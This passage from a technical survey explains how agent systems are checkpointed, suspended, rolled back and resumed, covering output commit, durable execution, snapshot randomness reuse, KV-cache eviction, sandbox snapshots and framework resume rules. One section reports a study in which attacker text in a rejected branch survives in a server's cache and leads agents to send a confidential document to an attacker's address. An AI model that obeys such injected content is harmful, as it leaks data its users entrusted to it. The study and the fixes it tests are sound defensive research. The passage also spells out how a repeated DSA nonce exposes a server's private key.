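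Coordinated checkpoints prevent this, and so do schemes in which processes attach extra information to their messages and take additional checkpoints when that information indicates a danger. All these methods need every process to take part. A company could use markers among its own agents, but its bank will not record its own state when a marker arrives, let alone return to that state later.

### The output commit problem

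Elnozahy and colleagues represent everything the system cannot control as one special process, the outside world, which can neither roll back nor help with recovery. A printer cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine cannot take back the cash it has dispensed. So before the system releases any output, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced that output, whatever fails afterwards. Strom and Yemini named this the output commit problem in 1985. The outside world may also be unable to resend input, so systems commonly save each incoming message before a program acts on it.

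With coordinated checkpoints alone, the rule adds a lot of overhead, because every process must save its state before any one of them can send something outside the system. Elnozahy and colleagues concluded that checkpoint-only recovery is a poor fit for programs that often communicate with the outside world. The usual alternative also logs every unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message. Between these events the code is deterministic, so the same starting state and the same event always produce the same result. After a failure, the system can restore an old checkpoint, replay the logged events in order and arrive at the state just before the failure. The assumption that the system can identify and log all such events is called piecewise determinism.

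A cautious system writes each event to permanent storage before the program may act on it. Strom and Yemini's method, optimistic recovery, lets processes continue before the log is complete and holds back only what leaves the system. In the patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, each process keeps a list that the system uses to determine when it can release an output. The list has one number for every process in the system, identifying the latest input to that process on which the list-keeping process's state depends. Each process attaches a copy of its list to every message it sends.

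For example, process 3 has handled seven inputs and has the list (4, 2, 7). Its eighth input arrives from process 1 with the list (5, 1, 6). Process 3 takes the larger number for each of the other processes and advances its own, giving (5, 2, 8). If it then has to send a payment instruction to a bank, the system holds the instruction until the logs contain process 1's inputs up to the fifth, process 2's up to the second and process 3's up to the eighth. After that, no failure can erase the inputs that led to the payment while leaving the payment in place.

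Under the patent's scheme, even an acknowledgement to an outside device counts as output, so the system sends two. The first confirms that the device's message has arrived, and the second confirms that the system has secured it, so the device no longer needs to keep a copy for recovery.

For the payment agent, output commit means the harness must store the manager's approval and the exact payment instruction on Monday before it contacts the bank. If the agent crashes, an operator can recover it from that record instead of Friday's checkpoint.

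If the harness crashes just after sending the instruction, its record still shows only that it was about to pay, not whether the bank received anything. In Strom and Yemini's system, the receiver numbers the messages it expects and deletes duplicates. A bank can offer a similar safeguard with an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat and act only once. The agent is better placed than the cash machine in the survey, because a bank keeps records that somebody can check.

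### Durable execution and identical requests

Durable execution engines, such as Temporal and Microsoft's Durable Functions, turned logging and replay into a service for ordinary business software. A developer writes a process as a normal program but puts each interaction with outside systems in a separate step. The engine logs the result of each step. If the server fails, the engine reruns the program from the first line on another server, but returns the logged result for every step already finished.

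A payment program might look up a supplier's account on Friday, wait for a manager's approval and then pay. If the server crashes on Monday morning after the approval, the restarted program calls the lookup step again and gets Friday's answer from the log, without contacting the database. The approval step likewise returns the manager's logged "yes". The log has no result for the payment step, so the engine carries it out. The replay rebuilds the program's memory, so the engine doesn't need a saved copy of it.

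Restoring a run by replaying its log works only if the code between the logged steps is deterministic. Suppose the program reads the server's clock and requires a second approval on Mondays. The original run began on a Friday and skipped that branch, but the replay on Monday takes it and reaches a step that is not in the log. Developers therefore have to get the time and any random numbers through the engine, which logs them. Changing the program while old runs are still waiting can cause the same mismatch. Temporal compares the steps that the replayed code requests with those in its log, and reports an error if they differ.

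If the server fails before logging a step's result, the log does not show whether the step took effect, so the engine normally retries it. The retry is safe if the step is idempotent or if the receiver recognises the repeat. The receiver can usually do this only if the second request is identical to the first, or at least carries the same key. For a bank payment, deterministic code with logged inputs produces the same amount, account and key on every attempt. If the step generates a new random key each time, the bank treats the retry as a separate request.

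A language model is more likely to break the assumption that a retry sends an identical request. If the model writes the payment reference in the same step that sends the payment, a retry may change both the reference and any key computed from it. Developers can avoid this by making the model call a separate step, so that the engine logs the reference before the payment step uses it. The model's response then counts as another unpredictable event, like the arrival of a message. This protection lasts only as long as the log entry, so the problem returns after a rollback to a point before the model wrote the reference.

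### One snapshot, several machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. The software that runs it can save a snapshot of its entire state, including memory, processor registers and disk, without help from the programs inside. The snapshot resembles the exact copy that the designers of CTSS wanted, but an operator can start it repeatedly or on many machines at once, whereas CTSS replaced each job image with a later one.

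Cloud companies start many machines from one snapshot because it saves time. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) explains that Amazon's Lambda service runs each customer's code in a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. Preparing the code for its first request frequently took up to 60 seconds, but restoring a snapshot of an already prepared machine could take as little as 4 milliseconds. Newer designs still start many machines from one snapshot. *Aquifer* (2026), for example, stores snapshots in shared memory and requires that a shared snapshot never change, so that every machine begins in an identical state.

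Identical machines cause problems for software that needs to be unique. In *When Virtual is Harder than Real* (2005), Garfinkel and Rosenblum warned that virtual machines could undermine many assumptions behind existing security designs. Later researchers credit them with first suggesting that reused snapshots might repeat secret values. In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010), Ristenpart and Yilek showed that this happened in popular software.

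Ristenpart and Yilek first tested web browsers. To open a secure connection, these browsers chose a random secret and sent it to the website in encrypted form. Ristenpart and Yilek started a browser, took a snapshot, visited one website, restored the snapshot and visited another. Firefox sent both websites the same secret in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux. Chrome did so on Linux if it had visited a secure site before the snapshot. The first website could then decrypt the user's session with the second. In Firefox, moving the mouse 100 pixels after each restoration prevented the repeat, because the browser drew fresh randomness from mouse movements.

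The attack on web servers was worse, because it revealed a long-term key. To sign a message under DSA, a standard signature method, the server picks a secret random number k and publishes two numbers, r and s. The first depends only on k and public values. The second is

s = k⁻¹(h + xr) mod q,

where h is a fingerprint of the message, x is the server's secret signing key and q is a public prime. If the server signs two different messages with the same k, then r is the same in both, and anyone who has the messages can calculate

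k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂) mod q, and then x = (s₁k − h₁) / r mod q.

With x, an attacker can impersonate the server. Ristenpart and Yilek tested whether the Apache web server would repeat k after being restored. Before each connection, Apache mixed the time in seconds, a process number and a piece of its own memory into its random number generator. After the server was restored, the last two were often the same as before, and the clock had gone back to the time of the snapshot. A script tried to connect every tenth of a second to catch the server as soon as it came back. The researchers restored each setup five times, giving ten pairs of runs to compare.

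| Virtual machine software | Clock correction | Host restart before every trial | Pairs that repeated k |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMware | Off | No | 6 of 10 |
| VMware | Off | Yes | 1 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | On | No | 10 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | On | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| VMware | On | No | 0 of 10 |
| VMware | On | Yes | 3 of 10 |

The restored machines often began answering requests before their clocks were corrected, so the correction could come too late to make the runs differ. On VirtualBox this happened in every trial. The trials were few, but a single repeated k is enough to expose the private key.

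Ristenpart and Yilek considered having programs ask the operating system for fresh random numbers immediately before use. They doubted that this would be enough, because a restoration also resets the operating system's own generator. Everspaugh, Zhai and colleagues confirmed this in *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014), finding that in some cases Linux's standard generator produced exactly the same sequence after every restoration.

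Part of the cause was the way Linux stored randomness. It collected unpredictable events, such as the timing of hardware interrupts, in one pool and produced output from another. It moved new randomness to the output pool only when a counter showed that this pool was running low and the first had enough to spare. A restored machine could therefore go on producing old numbers even after the first pool had collected new randomness. Everspaugh and colleagues tried to force a refresh by sending the machine artificial interrupts, but this took at least a few seconds. They designed a replacement generator, Whirlwind, which gathers new randomness when a machine resumes. They also judged FreeBSD's generator and three Windows generators unsafe after a restoration.

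Brooker and colleagues list uses of random numbers outside cryptography, such as request numbers, database keys and the idempotency keys that services use to recognise repeated requests. If an operator starts two copies of an accounts agent from one snapshot and gives each a different invoice to pay, both may generate the same idempotency key. A bank that checks only the key to prevent double payment would treat the second payment as a repeat of the first and never make it.

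Two clones restored from the same snapshot also cannot both continue its network connections, because the usual protocols assume that each end of a connection is a single machine. Opening new connections makes restoration take longer.

Ristenpart and Yilek's remedy, hedging, reduces the harm from a repeated random number. Before a cryptographic operation uses the number, a keyed hash function mixes it with the operation's other inputs, such as the message and the signing key. Two different messages then produce different values of k even if the random number repeats, so the DSA attack no longer works. They added hedging to OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, with little loss of speed. Hedging does not help a program that needs two different identifiers but has no differing inputs to mix in.

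The other approach is to make software detect the restoration. Brooker and colleagues proposed a Linux feature that erases marked pieces of memory when the system suspends a virtual machine. If a random number generator detects that its marked memory is blank, it gets a new starting value before producing anything. Programs can also mark passwords and keys to keep them out of the snapshot file, but they must then fetch them again from a secure source.

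Microsoft's version is a VM generation ID, a 128-bit number that the virtual machine software passes to the operating system inside the machine. Ordinary programs usually lack permission to read it, but Windows uses it in its built-in cryptography functions to avoid problems with clones. The number changes when someone restores a snapshot, clones a machine or recovers one from a backup, but not after an ordinary pause and resume or a move to another host. The operating system can therefore tell a machine that has simply continued from one that may have been rolled back or cloned. The distinction is less clear in a service like Lambda, where a machine restored once from its latest snapshot is, for practical purposes, the same machine only if the operator can be sure that nobody will ever start that snapshot again.

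Brooker and colleagues proposed a similar generation number for Linux that ordinary programs can read. Programs that watch the number must acknowledge each change, and the operator can hold back new requests until every such program has done so. A program that does slow work before acknowledging brings back some of the delay that the snapshot was supposed to remove.

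## Moving idle agents out of memory, 2024 to 2026

An idle agent's KV cache occupies memory on the accelerator that runs the model, usually a GPU, and its sandbox occupies memory and disk on an ordinary server. Engineers handle the two separately. A server can rebuild a lost cache from the text of the conversation, but rebuilding a lost sandbox may require repeating every command the agent ran in it.

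### How much memory a waiting agent holds

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values. To produce the next token, the model compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens, which determines how much weight each of their values gets. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. The size of the cache in bytes is

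2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens.

The factor of 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. Heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head dimension is the number of entries in each key or value. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes, so an agent with 100,000 tokens of context has a cache of about 33 GB. Moving the cache one way over a link that carries 25 GB per second takes 1.3 seconds, roughly twenty times as long as the CTSS drum needed for an average program.

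A typical server with eight H100 GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory and 1 TB of ordinary memory, according to *Idleness is Relative* (2026). The model takes about 140 GB at 2 bytes per number. That leaves GPU space for the caches of only about 15 agents of this size, and ordinary memory could hold another 30.

### Keep, move or discard

While an agent waits, the server can keep the agent's cache on the GPU, move it to ordinary memory, or discard it and recompute it from the text later. Which option uses the fewest resources depends mainly on how long the agent waits.

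Suppose the expected wait is w seconds. Moving the cache out and back takes m seconds, and recomputing it takes c seconds. If the cache has left the GPU, the returning agent also has to queue for q seconds until there is room. Ordinary memory costs a fraction a of what the same amount of GPU memory costs. Counting a second of queueing as equal to a second of occupied GPU memory gives these costs:

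| Choice | Cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | w | w is below (m + q) / (1 − a) |
| Move | m + q + aw | w is between the two limits |
| Discard | c + q | w is above (c − m) / a |

If the first limit is higher than the second, moving the cache is never the best choice, and the server should keep it for waits shorter than c + q and discard it for longer ones.

For the 33 GB cache, m is 2.6 seconds. The other values are assumptions for illustration: recomputing takes 10 seconds, ordinary memory costs a fiftieth as much as GPU memory, and there is no queue. With these values, the server should keep the cache for waits under 2.7 seconds, move it for waits up to about six minutes, and discard it for longer waits. A five-second queue raises the first limit to 7.8 seconds and leaves the second unchanged, because an agent has to queue whether its cache was moved or discarded.

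At these prices, holding the payment agent's cache in ordinary memory for a 63-hour weekend would cost as much as holding it in GPU memory for 75 minutes. Reading the text again on Monday would take ten seconds. A disk is slower than memory but cheaper, so moving the cache there would be worthwhile for longer waits.

For long conversations, moving a cache is better than recomputing it, because the time to move it grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the time to recompute it grows with the square of the length. *Idleness is Relative* reports that reloading is several times faster for the tens of thousands of tokens that agents accumulate, though earlier research found recomputing competitive for short requests.

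### Guessing how long a tool will take

Model-serving software originally took little account of tool calls. vLLM, a widely used open-source server, treats a request as finished once the model has produced its response, and evicts the request's cache if other requests need the space. This works for chat, where a person may take a minute to reply, but an agent often returns much sooner. *Continuum* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recorded 100 runs of a coding agent. The agent averaged 10.9 turns per task, and its tool calls averaged 0.9 seconds, which is less time than it takes to move a 33 GB cache in one direction.

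InferCept, a 2024 system by Abhyankar and colleagues, chose whether to keep, move or discard the cache at each tool call. Li and colleagues identify two weaknesses in it. First, it accounted for the time needed to reload a cache but not the time an evicted agent spends queuing for GPU space, which happens again at every turn. As reloading became faster, InferCept therefore kept fewer caches, although the queues were as long as before. Second, it held any cache it kept until the tool returned, however long that took.

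Continuum instead keeps each cache for a limited time, after which the server may evict it. It picks the time limit τ that gives the largest value of

P(τ) × (R + ηT) − τ.

P(τ) is the share of the tool's past calls that finished within τ seconds, R is the time needed to reload or recompute the cache, and T is the average time in the queue. The factor η measures how well an agent's progress predicts that it has less left to do. It is 1 if every task has the same number of steps. It is 0 if the steps already taken do not predict how many remain, because letting an agent keep its place then does not help short tasks finish first.

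Two tools with the same average duration can need different limits on how long the server keeps the cache. Suppose losing the cache adds 2.6 seconds of delay and there is no queue. If a tool always takes 10 seconds, the server would have to hold the cache for 10 seconds to save 2.6, so the best limit is zero. Another tool takes 1 second in nine calls out of ten and 91 seconds in the tenth, which also averages 10. With a limit of 1 second, the expected net saving is 0.9 × 2.6 − 1, or 1.34 seconds. The server should therefore keep the cache for 1 second and then give it up, which is close to what MVS did with logical swapping.

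Real tools are more like the second one. In the recorded runs, the slowest tenth of calls took up 52.5 per cent of the total time for a web-page fetcher and 94.1 per cent for the command that changes directory. Continuum's formula does have a bias towards short limits, because it applies a penalty for the whole of τ even when the tool returns early.

In tests that replayed recorded tasks, Continuum cut delays by a factor of 1.12 to 3.66 compared with other schedulers. With a live coding agent on a company's own machines, the factor reached 8.18. The agent also solved more tasks with Continuum, because the benchmark stops any task after 15 minutes and the slower systems reached that limit more often.

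*SAGA* (2026) also sets a time limit, but its default is the time within which 95 per cent of calls to that type of tool finish. For the second tool above, the limit would be 91 seconds instead of 1. SAGA shortens its limits when GPU memory is more than 70 per cent full and evicts caches at 90 per cent, so its long limits do the most harm on a busy server whose memory is not yet 70 per cent full.

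TokenCake, another recent system, moves the cache to ordinary memory and starts bringing it back before the tool's predicted return. Scherr's best simulated version of CTSS similarly loaded the next program while the current one was running. But as *TripleKV* (2026) points out, the returning cache needs GPU space before its agent can use it, which can delay another agent that is ready to run.

All these systems rely on predictions. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) proposes that tools instead report their progress as they run. A few per cent of calls account for two-thirds of all tool time, so reports from those few would help a great deal. For example, a long software test can usually report how many of its cases have finished. Much of this information is currently lost because one popular harness switches progress bars off, and agents run commands in ways that suppress or redirect the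 output for about five-sixths of tool time.

An agent waiting for a reply from a manager who has gone home for the weekend gets no progress reports. But the harness has a record that it asked a person rather than a program, and it could pass this on to the server. The server could then free the GPU memory immediately instead of waiting for a time limit to expire.

### Why a cache works with only one model

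A saved conversation can move from one model to another, but its KV cache cannot. A model computes keys and values with its own weights, the numbers it learned in training, and only that model's later calculations are fitted to use them. Another model will often have a different number of layers or heads, and then the cache does not fit. If the two models have the same shape, the server might load the cache without an error, but the second model would then be computing with keys and values that don't match its weights. Similarly, a core image from an IBM 7094 was useless on a computer with different instructions.

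A different model can use the saved text of a conversation because each model splits text into tokens and computes its own keys and values. Files in the sandbox depend on the software installed there, not on the model giving the commands. So if Anthropic retires the payment agent's model during a long wait, the harness can send the conversation to a newer model, which reads all of it again. An operator who stores caches on disk needs to record the exact model version with each one, because retraining a model changes its weights and therefore the keys and values it computes.

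### Cache left over from an abandoned branch

Some applications keep a session open on the model's server and send only the new text at each turn. The server supplies the rest of the conversation from its cache. If the application rejects part of the conversation and deletes it from its own record, the cache may still contain that part.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether this could change what an agent does. The agent had to deliver a confidential document, and its instructions authorised only the finance desk to receive it. Before the delivery, the agent explored a branch in which a retrieved document, a tool result or a user's message named an attacker's address. The application then rejected the branch and removed it from the conversation. The wording had three strengths, from a neutral mention of the address to a direct command. Testing each combination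 of source and wording on seven downloadable models gave 63 cases.

Zhang and Yang ran the last step of each case twice, once with the leftover cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned conversation. The new text sent to the model was identical in both runs and never contained the attacker's address. The agent sent the document to the attacker in 25 of the 63 cases with the leftover cache and in none with the rebuilt cache.

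A further test showed that the leftover cache's extra length alone did not cause this effect. When Zhang and Yang replaced the attacker's address in the rejected branch with the same number of neutral tokens, all 25 failures disappeared.

Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B each failed in all nine of their cases, Granite-3.3-8B in six, Qwen2.5-14B in one, and the other three models in none. These 25 failures show that the fault can cause real harm, but they are weak evidence of how common it is in deployed agents, because 24 of them came from three fairly small models and the researchers designed every case to provoke it. Even a neutral mention of the address was enough to trigger the fault in 7 of 21 cases.

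Using a framework's own rollback function did not help. Zhang and Yang repeated the test on five of the models with LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. LangGraph removed the rejected branch from its saved conversation, but it does not control the model server's cache, and the agent still sent the document to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases. An instruction to distrust rejected content reduced this to 14 in a separate test on the same five models. Nothing in the cache marks the branch as rejected, so the model cannot reliably follow the instruction.

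The server can fix the problem by rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to its length before the branch, or restoring a copy saved at that point. All three worked in every case where the researchers tried them. They estimate that on a server with 64 users, rebuilding one user's cache takes about 0.1 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds to clear and rebuild everyone's.

vLLM's automatic cache does not have this fault, because it reuses stored keys and values only for text that is actually in the new request. Zhang and Yang could not determine how commercial providers' hidden caches behave. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, expect the fault mainly in sessions that keep their state from turn to turn. They propose that every rollback record should link the restored files and conversation to the identifier of the server's cache, so that an auditor can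 check whether all of them went back together.

### Saving the sandbox

Cortex's *sandboxing agents part 2*, a company blog post, describes reasoning much like that of MIT's engineers sixty years earlier. Cortex's agents spent most of their time waiting for users, and the company wanted to pay only for sandboxes in use. It decided to save an idle sandbox, shut it down to free its server, and restore it when the user came back. Each sandbox was a microVM, so Cortex had to save the state of its processor and devices, its memory and its disk.

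E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for agents, lets applications request this kind of snapshot at any time. Wu and colleagues explain in *Safe to Resume?* that E2B then pauses the sandbox briefly, saves its files and memory, including any running programs, and lets it continue. To restore the snapshot, the application creates a new sandbox from it. A database program that was running in the old sandbox will also be running in the new one, with its data still in memory.

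The snapshot remains available until somebody deletes it, and an application can start any number of sandboxes from it. An application can therefore use the same request to suspend an agent, roll it back or fork it, depending on what the application does afterwards.

Pausing an E2B sandbox takes about four seconds per gigabyte of memory, according to E2B's documentation. This delay is negligible for an agent that will be idle all weekend, but it becomes a serious problem if an operator wants a checkpoint after every turn to limit the work lost in a crash, or if an agent tries several approaches and keeps returning to an earlier state. The research systems Crab and DeltaBox address these more frequent saves.

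### Crab and the turns that change nothing

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) first measured the effect of saving too little state. They crashed the sandbox once during each of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. When they restored only the conversation, 6 per cent of the tasks succeeded with the model's recorded responses replayed, and 28 per cent succeeded with a live model, which could repair some of the damage. Restoring the files as well raised success to 48 per cent in the replay but only 34 per cent with the live model, which sometimes made things worse by trying to fix missing programs.

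Saving everything after every turn avoids these failures but can overwhelm the server's disks. Saving a gigabyte of program memory from each of 64 sandboxes at the same time took 47 seconds. Crab reduces the load by checking what each turn has changed.

1. When the agent has finished its tool calls, it sends the results to the model. Crab passes the request on and treats it as the end of the turn.
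2. Crab checks which files, programs and parts of memory have changed since the last checkpoint.
3. While the model is working on its response, Crab saves the files, the programs, both or neither.
4. If the response arrives before the save is complete, Crab holds it back until the save has finished.

Between 70 and 87 per cent of turns needed no checkpoint, depending on the agent. Crab missed no changes in 2,063 turns that the researchers had labelled by hand. It wrongly reported file changes in 2.3 per cent of the turns that had changed no files, which only led to unnecessary saves. Saving files usually took less than a tenth of a second and saving programs up to a second. The model's median response time was between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds, so most saves caused no delay.

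In the main test, with one crash per task, Crab recovered correctly every time. Restoring only the conversation worked in 8 to 13 per cent of tasks. Restoring both the conversation and files worked in 28 to 42 per cent of tasks on Terminal-Bench, but in every task on SWE-bench, where the agent only has to produce a code fix. The payment agent, which has one file and no running programs, is more like the SWE-bench agents.

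Crab's running times were within 1.9 per cent of those for tasks with no crashes and no checkpoints. Taking a full checkpoint after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a server. These tests replayed recorded responses from tasks the agents had already solved, so they measured how well Crab restored the sandbox, not how a live model would behave afterwards.

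Crab also has to avoid repeating work after a crash. Some agents run inside the sandbox, and Crab does not save the agent's own program at every turn, so the restored agent may be a few turns behind its files. If it continued from there, it might add the same line to a file twice. Crab therefore answers the agent's repeated requests from a log, without rerunning the old commands, until the agent has caught up.

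If a crash interrupts a command and the agent runs outside the sandbox, Crab instead sends the command again to the restored sandbox. This is safe if the command changes only files in the sandbox, because the restoration has undone any partial changes, but not if it has external effects.

The test most like swapping used cheap cloud servers that the provider can take back at short notice. After a 60-second warning, Crab saved each sandbox and later restored it on another server. Saving and restoring together took a median of 0.71 seconds. Even with five such interruptions per task and a slow shared disk, the median task took about 3 per cent longer.

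### DeltaBox and millisecond rollbacks

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reduced the work needed for each save rather than the number of saves. In coding tasks where an agent explored many possible solutions, an average step changed 12.2 per cent of the memory used by the agent's program and about 0.005 per cent of its files, so copying everything at each save mostly duplicated unchanged data.

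DeltaBox stores files in layers. At a checkpoint, it makes the current layer read-only and adds an empty one on top for later changes. To roll back, it switches to the older set of layers, which takes the same time no matter how many steps the agent goes back.

To save the running program, DeltaBox uses a standard Linux operation that duplicates a process. The duplicate initially shares all its memory with the original, and Linux copies a page of memory only when one of them changes it. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and, to roll back, creates a new running process from it. In the background, it also writes the program's state to a file using CRIU, a Linux tool for saving and restoring processes. DeltaBox takes these steps only when the agent has quiesced. If the agent has other programs or threads running at that point, DeltaBox uses only the CRIU file.

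The researchers compared average times on the same coding tasks, running E2B and a similar product, CubeSandbox, on their own server.

| System | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox, from a frozen twin | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| DeltaBox, from a CRIU file | 10.83 ms | 9.29 ms |

DeltaBox's checkpoints caused no delay because they ran while the agent was waiting for the model. In complete runs, saving and restoring took 41.5 per cent of the time with E2B and 1 to 2 per cent with DeltaBox.

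Part of this gap exists because DeltaBox saves less than E2B. E2B restores an entire virtual machine, while DeltaBox restores one agent's processes and task files inside a machine that keeps running. DeltaBox does not restore the operating system's own state or files elsewhere on the machine. Guo and colleagues also combine CRIU with file-system snapshots in PLANARIAN, and modified the procedure so that saves stay small even after a rollback.

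The frozen twins also take up memory. When they were left to accumulate, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox's fastest restore is therefore of little use for an agent that will be idle for days, since suspending it is meant to free memory. The operator would do better to delete the twin and keep the CRIU file, or to save the whole virtual machine and shut it down.

Dong and colleagues describe a restored agent as "entirely unaware of the rollback". IBM set a similar requirement for TSO jobs after a swap. A rollback does not undo changes to a remote database, so Dong and colleagues suggest using transactions that the remote service can cancel, holding back outputs until the system has confirmed them, or reversing the changes with later actions.

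## What agent frameworks save and what they repeat on resumption

Crab and DeltaBox save the machine an agent works on. Most developers instead rely on whatever checkpoints come with the framework they build on or the finished coding agent they use. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues sorted twelve checkpoint systems for agents into three groups by recovery boundary.

| | Framework state | Workspace files | Whole machine |
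|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | LangGraph, CrewAI | Hermes, Cline, Claude Code | E2B, Crab, DeltaBox |
| What it saves | Messages, results so far, next step | The project's files | Files, memory and running programs |
| When | After each step or task | Before or after the agent changes files | In E2B, when the application asks |
| What it leaves out | Files and running programs | Running programs, installed software, files elsewhere | The harness's record, if the harness runs outside the machine |
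| How a user restores it | Run the task again under its old identifier, or pick an older checkpoint | A command or a menu in the agent | In E2B, start a new sandbox from the snapshot |

None of them includes the bank's records.

### Framework state: LangGraph and CrewAI

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, represents a task as a graph. Each node is an ordinary function that may call a model or a tool, and the links between nodes determine which run next. The graph advances in super-steps, and all the nodes due in a super-step run together. According to LangChain's documentation page *Checkpointers*, the framework saves a checkpoint at the end of every super-step. The checkpoint holds the values of the graph's variables, such as the messages so far, and the names of the nodes to run next.

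Developers can choose when LangGraph writes its checkpoints. In "sync" mode, it finishes writing before the next step starts. In "async" mode, it writes during the next step, so a crash may lose the latest checkpoint. In "exit" mode, it writes only when the run ends, fails or stops to wait for a person. All three modes would save the payment agent's state on Friday evening. But if the server crashed on Monday between the payment and the ledger entry, "exit" mode would leave only Friday's checkpoint, which has no record of the payment.

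Each checkpoint belongs to a thread, which is one conversation or task with its own identifier. To resume a thread, the application runs the graph again with the same identifier. If it also names an older checkpoint in the thread, LangGraph skips the nodes before that checkpoint and reruns the later ones, including their model calls and requests to outside services. LangGraph keeps notes shared by several threads in a separate store, which LangChain describes as outside the graph state, so returning to an older checkpoint does not change them.

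CrewAI organises work either as a crew, a team of agents with assigned tasks, or as a flow, a set of functions that trigger one another. According to CrewAI's *Checkpointing*, a checkpoint contains the configuration, the original inputs, the agents' memory, the outputs of finished tasks and the history of events. By default, CrewAI writes a checkpoint after each completed task. If an automatic write fails, it logs the error and carries on, so the latest checkpoint available after a crash may be older than the operator expects.

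CrewAI also has a terminal program for browsing checkpoints, with commands to resume or fork a run. Before forking, a user can edit the output of a finished task, and CrewAI then reruns the later tasks with the edited text. This is useful for experiments, but someone with access to the payment agent's checkpoints could also replace the supplier's bank account and continue from there.

### Workspace files: Hermes, Cline and Claude Code

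Coding agents mostly save the files they work on. Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, and Cline, which runs inside a code editor, both keep snapshots in a "shadow" Git repository, separate from the project's own history. Git is the standard program for tracking versions of files.

Hermes has checkpoints switched off by default because, according to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, most users never roll back and the snapshots take up a good deal of disk space. When checkpoints are on, Hermes takes a snapshot before the agent writes a file or runs a command it recognises as destructive, at most once per directory per conversation turn. It keeps up to 20 snapshots per project and skips files larger than 10 MB. It takes no snapshots when the agent runs its commands in a container, so an operator who isolates the agent for safety cannot use them to undo its mistakes.

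The `/rollback` command first saves the current files so the user can undo the rollback. It then restores the files that Hermes changed, except any that the user has edited since. Hermes detects those edits by comparing each file with a fingerprint of what it last wrote there.

The same command removes only the latest turn from the conversation. If the agent changed files in each of the last five turns and the user restores the files to how they were before those changes, four of the five turns stay in the conversation and describe work that is no longer in the files. The user can remove them with `/undo`, which changes only the conversation.

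By default, Cline takes a checkpoint after each file change or terminal command. Each checkpoint is linked to a position in the conversation, and Wu and colleagues report that the user can restore the files, the conversation or both. If the user restores only the files, the agent's conversation still includes everything it did to the newer version. Wu and colleagues also place Anthropic's Claude Code in this group. Its file rewinding tracks only changes made with certain editing tools, so it would not restore a file that the agent deleted with a shell command.

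Many of these systems save only between actions. Inspect, the UK government's AI Security Institute's framework for testing AI models, takes checkpoints only between an agent's turns and never pauses a running tool call. TSO likewise let a job's activity stop before copying the job.

### Waiting for an approval

In LangGraph, a developer stops a run for approval by calling a function named `interrupt()` inside a node. LangChain describes what happens next.

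1. The call raises an exception, Python's way of abandoning a function partway through.
2. LangGraph catches the exception, saves the graph's state and passes the question to the application.
3. When the person answers, the application runs the graph again with the same thread identifier and the answer.
4. LangGraph starts the interrupted node again from its first line. This time `interrupt()` returns the answer, and the node continues past it.

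LangGraph has to restart the node and repeat the part that had already run, because its checkpoint records which node comes next but not which line Python had reached or what its temporary variables contained. CTSS saved the program counter and all of the program's memory, so the program could continue at the next instruction.

If the payment agent's node emails the manager and then calls `interrupt()`, the manager gets a second email after approving the payment. A second email is only annoying, but a node that creates a payment order before the call would create two orders. LangChain tells developers to put such actions after the call or in a separate node, or to make them idempotent. It also advises them to look up prices, stock levels and policies again after a long wait. Some developers have thought the restart was a bug, but a reply in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread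 on LangChain's forum, calls it "the contract", meaning that it is intended behavior.

Asking two questions in one node is riskier, because LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. Suppose a node asks the manager whether an invoice's amount is right, but only if the invoice is above a certain limit. It then asks whether the account is right. The manager answers "yes" about the amount, and while the node waits for the second answer, somebody raises the limit above the invoice's amount. The manager then answers "no" about the account. When the node starts again, it skips the question about the amount, so LangGraph matches the question about the account with the first saved answer, "yes".

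If a company already has a separate approval system, LangChain recommends treating the resumption only as a sign that somebody has come back, and having the node get the decision from the approval system. A stray request to resume the payment agent would then not authorise a payment.

LlamaIndex Workflows, another framework, offers two ways to wait. LlamaIndex's *Human in the Loop* recommends asking the question in one step and receiving the answer in another, so nothing before the question runs again. The other way, a function called `wait_for_event`, waits in the middle of a step and repeats everything before the wait, much as LangGraph does. LlamaIndex also tells developers to cancel the original run once they have saved it for another process to continue, because otherwise two copies exist, one of them still waiting in memory. According to CloudWeGo's *Eino* manual, the Eino framework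 also reruns an interrupted node, and the node's original input is lost unless the developer saved it first.

### Three rules for finished work

When Khan compared what LangGraph, CrewAI and LlamaIndex Workflows promise about finished work, the three rules were these.

| Framework | Written rule | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | A restored run does not repeat completed work | Nothing, if the rule holds |
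| LlamaIndex Workflows | Completed steps do not run again, but an unfinished step restarts from the top, and so does the code before a wait | Make every step safe to repeat |
| LangGraph | Saved results replace finished tasks, but an interrupted node restarts | Keep external effects out of the part of a node that comes before a wait |

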